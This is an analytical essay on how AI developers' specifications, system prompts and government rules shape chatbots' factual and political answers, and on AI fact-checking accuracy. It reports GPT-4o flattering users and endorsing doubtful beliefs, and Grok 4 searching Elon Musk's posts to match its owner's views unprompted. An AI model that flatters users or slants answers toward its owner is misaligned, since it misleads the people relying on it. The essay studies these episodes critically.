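OpenAI published the latest version of its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It is built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

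OpenAI says that in factual disputes its models should be objective by default and avoid steering users toward an agenda. Its 2025 text asked models to describe the significant views on a contested topic and give more weight to those with better evidence. In August 2026, the company also clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters when a user asks why the left is more violent, because the question assumes that it is.

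Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults in the Model Spec, so explicit instructions can override them. OpenAI made them defaults so that a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, which keeps the change visible. But the instruction can also come from a business that builds an app on OpenAI's model, and that business outranks the app's users. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version of the Spec that users may not be aware of such instructions. A campaign group could therefore offer a chatbot that gives only one side's figures on political violence. OpenAI's usage policies might forbid this, but the default would not prevent it.

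OpenAI accepts a stricter rule for its own products, pledging never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". This rules out the quickest way for the company to slant an answer, but the pledge doesn't mention training text, graders or search. OpenAI's 2025 text also limited how far ChatGPT could be adapted to particular countries, with an exception where the law requires it.

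Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Unlike OpenAI, which writes mainly for human readers, Anthropic writes mainly for the model. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the constitution's honesty rules, under which Claude should be truthful, transparent and calibrated (no more and no less confident than the evidence justifies), among other things. On political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to be balanced where informed people disagree over values or unclear evidence, and to answer plainly where the evidence is clear.

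The companies differ most clearly on official sources. Anthropic tells Claude to follow the evidence even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. OpenAI's 2025 text relied more on reliable sources and scientific consensus, and was less direct about what to do when an official body departs from them. A model that deferred to the CDC would have changed its answer on vaccines and autism in November 2025, when the agency changed its webpage, while Anthropic's rule gives Claude no reason to. But under that rule, a model that Anthropic trained judges the evidence. The companies also treat business customers differently. Anthropic lets them restrict what Claude will discuss, but doesn't let them use it to deceive their users.

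Neither document names a person who settles a particular dispute, but both give the company the final decision. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct its values, because training may have given it mistaken beliefs. OpenAI's new text likewise requires its models to support correction and to flag any disagreement with a decision. This is a sensible precaution against a model that is wrong, but it also means the model should do no more than object when the company's staff are wrong.

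OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance, tested on scenarios that cover the Spec, rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. If he is right, those examples give models little guidance on disputed facts, which are usually difficult cases.

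### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt, which included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as VentureBeat reported. Users were able to find the line because xAI left its prompts open to them. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee who came from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture had added it without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). The company removed it after users complained. Like the Sedition Act, the instruction protected particular people in power from criticism, though it punished nobody.

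For several hours in May, Grok told people about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares this episode with the February one. The explanation was again that an employee had changed the prompt unilaterally, and xAI soon disabled the addition. If both explanations are accurate, xAI had no working check to stop a single employee from changing what Grok told the public.

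The changes that summer were company policy. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by giving it the prompts xAI had used at different times. The 16 May version said it could not answer "without neutral statistics" when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI was prompting Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and the recreated version said that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

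The June and July answers could both be true, because one is about deaths and the other about incidents. Under the new prompt, Grok used a different measure, which was enough to reverse the impression it gave without a false statement. A fact-checker who tested each sentence separately might have passed both answers.

Other Grok answers changed over the same days. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July it said there were only two. It told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). It also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On 11 July it instructed Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed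 politically incorrect answers.

The *New York Times* put 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). Prompts could therefore shift Grok's answers considerably, but not always in the direction Musk wanted. A business version that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the prompt caused much of the slant. The test measured only political direction, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

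Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, although xAI had not instructed it to. xAI explained that when users asked for the model's opinion, it inferred that it should match the views of xAI or Musk, according to The Decoder (2025). The company then rewrote the prompt to require "independent analysis." A rule that only banned developers from ordering a model to agree with its owner would not have prevented this behavior.

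The newspaper could run its test only because it had xAI's old prompts. A developer that kept its prompts secret could have made the same changes with less risk of discovery. xAI has released newer models since July 2025, so the measured shift doesn't show how Grok answers today. Musk kept control of both Grok and X when his company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026.

### Three changes at OpenAI

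OpenAI's problems with ChatGPT had more to do with pleasing users than with its owners' politics. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then its main model, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and endorsed doubtful beliefs. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the measurements looked good and the company released the update.

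A model with this fault is likely to agree with a conservative that the left is more violent and with a progressive that the right is. Both users become more certain, and neither has a reason to complain. OpenAI was still working on the problem in October 2026, when it reduced overly flattering language in GPT-6 for people on its free and cheapest plans. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the existing version as their main model, so OpenAI's customers could get different answers depending on what they paid.

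On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that some versions of GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before they answered, because users preferred faster replies. It also unintentionally shortened reasoning in the "Extended" setting, which people choose when accuracy matters more than speed. For more than three weeks, those people got less reasoning than they had chosen, and nothing in the answers indicated this. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February and disclosed the mistake.

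### The developer and the minister

Someone who receives a correction direction in Singapore knows which minister issued it and can appeal. When Grok began to emphasise incidents over deaths, the researchers who had counted the deaths got no notice. xAI twice blamed an unnamed employee. Users can press a thumbs-down button, and OpenAI accepts public comments on its rules, but when a model contradicts a study, neither OpenAI nor xAI has a procedure for the researchers to submit evidence and receive a decision with reasons.

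However, a developer has much less power over the speaker than a government does. It can't fine or jail anyone, and The Online Citizen would surely prefer an unfavourable answer from ChatGPT to a bill for a newspaper notice. But a chatbot may leave out a disputed statement, so its readers have nothing to compare the answer with, unlike people who see a minister's notice.

### Whether users can leave

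The usual reply to worries about AI developers' power is that users can leave. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for giving broad freedom to businesses that build on its models. It trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". Switching chatbots is easier than avoiding a government minister's decisions about what is false, since many chatbots are free and opening another takes a minute.

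People do switch chatbots. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to about 65% a year later, while Gemini's rose from about 6% to more than 20%. A company that can lose a quarter of its share in a year does not have a secure position. But the two chatbots together still had more than four-fifths of the visits, and website visits leave out the answers people get inside other products.

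Avoiding one developer's model is harder when other companies build products on it. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to Copilot may still get answers from an OpenAI model. Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's models for a new version of its Siri assistant. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models may not know about every system message OpenAI inserts, so the customers who are supposed to discipline the market may not see everything they are buying. On X, people read Grok's replies under other users' posts without having chosen to use Grok. Competing assistants can also rely on the same sources. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, in October 2025, and within three months ChatGPT was citing it in some answers.

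Switching to another model doesn't always produce a different answer. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, and they differed only on whether the third was Albert Einstein or Henry Ford. The question is a matter of opinion, and some agreement is to be expected. On a question of fact, agreement helps users if the models are right, but if all three have learned the same mistake, trying each of them will only make a user more confident in it.

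Users also have to notice a problem before they can leave over it, and hardly anyone who asks about political violence will ask again in a month and compare the answers. Some who do leave will choose whichever chatbot agrees with them, so competition discourages answers that users dislike, which are not always the false ones. The complaint that led Musk to change Grok came from a user who thought it too progressive, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had scored well with users before its release.

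Businesses may be in a stronger position than the public because they can test a model on hundreds of questions before they sign a contract. xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, while the public on X got the version with them. If Grok's answers contradict a researcher's findings, the researcher can close any account they have, but other users will still get the same answers.

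## AI systems as fact-checkers

Many people now ask chatbots whether a statement is true. On X, they can do this publicly by tagging Grok in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok replies with an answer. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Thomas Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. Users choose which posts to question, but the company that runs the chatbot shapes the verdicts. xAI, which runs Grok, rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times during those months.

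### How a model checks a claim

A human or automatic fact-checker has to pick out a claim, find evidence, reach a verdict and justify it, according to *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023). After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, for example, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. A chatbot asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" has to detect the claim in the question, search for reports, find that they contradict it and explain why. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put this question to six chatbots, and all six rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

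Picking out the claim is harder when a post mixes several claims with opinion, as PolitiFact's single ratings for bundles of claims showed. Wack and Warren used another language model to sort 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted. The posts that users ask about can also skew toward one party without any decision by xAI. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of the study by Renault and colleagues, found that both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about posts by Republicans.

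A model's accuracy as a fact-checker seems to depend most on how well it finds evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models released by early 2025 could place more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with equal weight for each of the six ratings. Standard models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

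That last score reflects the models' judgement less than it seems to, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the system retrieved the right summary at least 96% of the time. A model mostly had to recognise an answer and repeat it. This is useful for old rumours that keep coming back, but a new rumour has no verdict to retrieve yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put false claims to chatbots before and after it published articles about them. After publication, Grok and one Gemini model correctly answered that some pictures of Earth were not real, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

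NPR also cites research by Wack, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. This is often the case in the first days of a war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes X users turning to Grok while recycled videos and AI-generated footage of fake strikes spread.

A model can be too cautious when it gives a verdict. *LiveFact* (2026), a test built on recent news, tested GPT-5.2 on 1,390 false claims, along with evidence that contradicted them. The model called 83% of the claims fake and only three real, and in most of the other cases it withheld a definite verdict. This caution can do harm if an authority expects speakers to prove their statements, because the authority can then treat "unverified" as "false".

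An AI fact-checker's written reason can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In October 2026, when the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI summarized a document they were given, they added unsupported claims to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did so in 5.6% of its summaries, so newer models are not reliably better at this. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models' reasoning about scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. GPT-5's reasoning matched the humans' in only 19% of 158 cases, although a panel of AI judges accepted most of the rest as well supported.

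Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers on X named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. When Grok calls a post false, readers and the person who wrote it therefore usually have no specific source to examine or dispute.

### How often the verdicts are right

NewsGuard regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Ten of them repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). But the chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31% of the time in 2024, so the share of responses that answered without repeating the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated a new set of claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's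 *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

NPR got a better result in July 2026, when the six chatbots it tested debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI-written summaries that search engines place above their links failed more often than the links did. Google objected that the test questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

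NewsGuard and NPR used only false claims in their tests, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got a perfect score. X users also ask Grok about true posts. Grok gave a definite verdict on 19,042 of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample and called 51.4% of them true. In a smaller sample, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts that Perplexity could not settle. Agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people who have investigated the posts.

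Renault and colleagues compared chatbots' verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. In the latest version of their study, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). When professionals disagree this much, agreement with them is a poor measure of truth. In the earlier version, based on 100 posts, the public Grok bot agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that xAI offers to software developers did better than the public bot. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

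An AI system's answer to the same question can also change from day to day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks in which the charity put the same questions to leading models every day. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

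### When most claims are true

An accuracy rate measured on people's questions to Grok would not hold for a platform that checked every post, because false claims would be a much smaller share of the total. If a platform checked 100,000 claims, of which 2% were false, a checker that was right 95% of the time on true and false claims alike would correctly label 1,900 claims false and wrongly label 4,900 true claims false.

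| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker labels them false | 1,900 | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| Checker leaves them alone | 100 | 93,100 | 93,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The checker catches 95% of the false claims, but 4,900 of the 6,800 claims it labels false, or 72%, are true. The platform could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones because 5% of the 98,000 true claims is more than 95% of the 2,000 false ones. If half the claims were false, as with the posts people ask Grok about, the same checker would produce 47,500 correct labels and 2,500 wrong ones, so only 5% of its labels would be wrong.

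Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 claims, 2% of which are false, and judges 95% of both true and false claims correctly. It would label 6,800 claims false, but 4,900 of those would be true. For nine in ten of its "false" labels to be right, it would have to judge about 99.8% of true claims correctly. Alternatively, people could review the labels before the platform publishes them. They would read 6,800 claims instead of 100,000 and miss only the 100 false claims that the system didn't label. If the platform skips this review to save money, the people who made the 4,900 true claims have to appeal the labels themselves.

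The checker may also make more mistakes on one political side's claims than on the other's. If each of two parties' supporters made 49,000 of the true claims, and the checker was right on 97% of one side's and 93% of the other's, it would wrongly label 1,470 claims from the first side and 3,430 from the second. Its overall accuracy on true claims would still be 95%. Nobody at the company would have intended this difference, and finding it would require measuring the error rate for each side.

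### Five checkers or one

One way to reduce errors is to ask several checkers and take the majority verdict. If five checkers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five are right 59.0% of the time, exactly four 32.8%, and exactly three 7.3%, so the majority is right about 99% of the time. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

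Suppose five AI fact-checkers are each right 90% of the time. If they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is also right 90% of the time. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. If, for example, all five rely on the same mistaken article for 8% of claims, the majority can be right at most 92% of the time, and all five will confidently agree on a falsehood for the other 8%.

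*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for how correlated errors reduce the value of using several checkers. If N checkers' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 for independent mistakes, 1 for identical ones), the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The group is therefore equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent checkers. With ρ at 0.5, five checkers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to slightly less than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine models and found it equivalent to two independent ones.

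There is fairly strong evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

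Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share errors about the news, because a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could cause many models to be marked wrong on the same question. Grok and Perplexity often contradicted each other, so they did not always fail together. Still, a vote among models can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority verdict of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not show which model was right.

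A majority vote among AI checkers helps more when the checkers work differently. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three setups, each with different examples and context, to classify speakers at council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each setup's errors were ones the other two didn't make, and the majority vote did better than any single setup. So one model can catch some of its own mistakes this way, though far fewer than independent checkers would.

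Errors can go undetected when one model audits another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks mistakes they share as correct. A ministry or platform that treats agreement among several models as confirmation may be counting one judgement several times. The same can happen when human reviewers see the machine's verdict first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting human and AI judgements separately before combining them.

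### What labels do to readers

Labeling some statements also affects what people believe about unlabeled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. In one experiment with 1,568 participants, people who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw a "FALSE" stamp on some of the false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

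David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this reaction is "actually perfectly rational", since readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled story has passed a check or was never checked. The effect disappeared when the researchers also put "Verified" tags on true stories. Few systems do this. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organisations rated as true only 8% of the claims they checked, and X's Community Notes, through which users write and rate corrections, cannot display a note that confirms a post.

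Warnings can also make people doubt accurate news. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks and other interventions against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made factual information seem less credible. Labels on other stories may therefore make an unlabelled true story seem more or less credible, depending on whether readers take them as a sign that someone is checking or as a reason to distrust the news in general.

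An experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2024, showed what wrong AI verdicts can do. They gave 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favourable to each party. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw human fact-checks, some also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts.

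ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it labelled only 3 of the 20 true ones as true, called 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the four mislabelled headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the group that saw no checks, and belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9.12 points higher. Overall, its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, measured as the gap between the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks widened that gap by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines.

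ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a more accurate model would mislabel fewer headlines, but readers can probably still believe wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Renault and colleagues later ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

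Fact-checks don't necessarily become less persuasive when readers know that AI helped to produce them. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people, some of whom learned of AI's role in the fact-checks they read. The checks still improved readers' ability to tell true from false. A chatbot's political reputation matters more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT's ability to correct people's beliefs fell by 28% when they were told it was biased against their party. A politician can therefore weaken a chatbot's verdicts by accusing it of bias, even when the verdicts are right.

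### The case for automatic checking

The strongest practical argument for AI fact-checking is that people cannot check claims as quickly or in such volume. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's median reply came after 59 seconds. X displayed a Community Note on only 3.3% of the same posts, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The 39 professional organisations published about 118,000 checked claims between 1995 and 2025, while Grok and Perplexity received more than 13 times as many requests in about eight months. An AI check also costs far less than a journalist's working day, which matters most for claims too local or minor for a newsroom to take up.

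Automatic checkers can also rate claims as true. Grok rated about half the posts that users questioned in early 2026 as accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming these posts, but X hides such notes under its rules. Human fact-checkers choose what to check, and they mostly choose falsehoods. A checker that answers every question reduces the power that comes from choosing cases, but its developer still controls the verdicts.

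There is some evidence that AI checks persuade people of different politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that searches the web and X, decides whether it has enough evidence, and drafts a correction. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes through Community Notes, clearly marked as AI-written. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found these notes helpful more often than human notes. The difference was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smallest on the right. Raters also tended to consider the AI notes less opinionated and better sourced.

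Li and Bakker measured helpfulness rather than accuracy, although raters who can follow a source can notice some errors. The AI notes also did little or no better than human notes on posts about AI-generated content. An LSE USAPP blog article (2025) describes another experiment, in which 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing statements Donald Trump had actually made, most of them false. It concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts.

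In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. This limits the harm from wrong verdicts and the benefit of right ones. Both would grow if a platform attached verdicts to the posts themselves, where every reader would see them.

Automatic checking may also reduce the number of checks done by people. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated that requests for Community Notes, notes written and contributors all fell in the three months after Grok's launch on X. AI systems wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026. But in the 2025 tests by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT models with web search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 44% to 59% of their answers. If fact-checkers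 lose readers or funding because people turn to chatbots, the chatbots will have fewer human investigations to draw on.

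## Government rules on what AI models may say

Governments can influence a chatbot's answers by setting conditions for the company that runs it, without ordering corrections or prosecuting anyone. In China, developers have to show that a chatbot handles political questions acceptably before they release it. In the United States, the federal government has set terms for the models it buys, and some officials have threatened action against companies whose models they believe have a hidden political slant.

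### China's test before release

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only for research or for its own staff is exempt.

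Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national ideals. A service may not produce content that promotes subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, damages the country's image, or spreads "false and harmful information". The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved, because all language models make mistakes. The final version requires only effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. But it kept the ban on damaging the country's image, which can apply to a true statement, as seditious libel did in England.

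In China, a developer whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Regulators have applied this rule to chatbots for the general public. Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first to open to everyone, at the end of August 2023, and by the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services. A company that builds an app on a model already filed can use a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

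In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the tests that developers have to run. The tests cover 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values and apply to every service. Only developers of services with special safety needs, such as medical information, also have to test for content that badly contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. Each developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering the risks and tests its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

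The committee also specified a test of refusals, with one set of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. To pass, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes, among other subjects. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model has to talk about the party's history in ways that are acceptable under the list of risks.

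The thresholds push developers who want to be confident of passing to be stricter than the rule requires. A model that refuses 95% of sensitive questions in the long run would pass a test of 300 random ones only slightly more than half the time. One that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

Officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the CAC was testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies, asking many questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what to change, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

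The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides what a chatbot may say before the public can use it. A rejected developer's main recourse is to change the model and try again, and it has a strong commercial reason to do that instead of arguing. Users can complain about a service to the provider or to regulators. But if a chatbot won't repeat a historian's accurate account, the historian has no hearing at which to prove that it is accurate.

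Under the Measures, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn the user or restrict or suspend the account, keep a record and report it. Foreign services that break the rules can be blocked, much as Singapore blocks websites.

China has since added to these rules. Providers have had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. On 1 November 2025, the security tests became a national standard. The next month, the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The 2023 content duties stayed in place.

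### What the US government will buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. In it, he complained that one major model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Google had paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, after users found errors of this kind.

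The order tells agency heads to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

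The first principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already ask of their models. Under it, a model would describe the evidence on Tylenol and autism as inconclusive. The second is harder to apply neutrally because the order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it names no conservative idea. It defines DEI to include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these concepts involve factual questions that researchers can test, such as whether lenders reject black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. A vendor that wants to keep its contract may prefer a model that says little about the results.

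In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both of the order's principles but leaves DEI out of the definition of neutrality. That makes the memo more even-handed than the order, although agencies still have to follow both documents.

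Agencies must ask every vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model (such as a model card, which usually covers training, risks and test scores), guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If an agency wants more, as it might for a chatbot that the public will use, it can ask for:

- the system prompt, especially any instructions for questions on which the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
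- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matching questions about opposing political positions
- any training done outside the United States
- any change made to comply with the rules of another government, which would include Colorado's as well as China's.

Vought also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training.

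Under Trump's order, vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. The instruction that made Grok "politically incorrect" in July 2025 might therefore have met that principle if government users could easily read it. The truth-seeking requirement would still apply, but Grok's June answer about deaths and its July answer about incidents could both have met it.

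If a model breaks the order's principles, the vendor gets a reasonable time to fix it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Nobody faces a fine or prison under the order for what a model said, and a civil servant who passes on a false answer commits no offence under it.

The agency that buys a model decides whether it is truthful, which can give the agency the same conflict of interest as a minister in Singapore. Suppose an employee of the health department asks a model whether vaccines cause autism, and the model's answer is no. The department includes the CDC, whose website no longer rules out a link. Neither the order nor the memo makes the CDC's position the test of truth, but the department would judge a complaint that the answer was biased.

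Under ordinary federal contract law, a vendor can challenge the termination of its contract before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, but only after the agency has acted. The order gives nobody a new right to sue, so a researcher could not sue under it if a vendor trained its model to avoid the researcher's findings.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which buys technology and other goods for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that included the principles. The draft clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Outsiders can otherwise see little of how agencies have applied the order, because Vought did not require agencies to publish vendors' disclosures, employees' complaints or their own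 decisions. A dispute may therefore become public only if a contract ends badly. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

The order could also change what the public sees. Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate commercial models, and a vendor can comply by adding special instructions for government customers. xAI similarly sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions. But a developer may find it simpler to train one model that satisfies its largest customers, and the public would then use a model that reflects an agency's view of neutrality.

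### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

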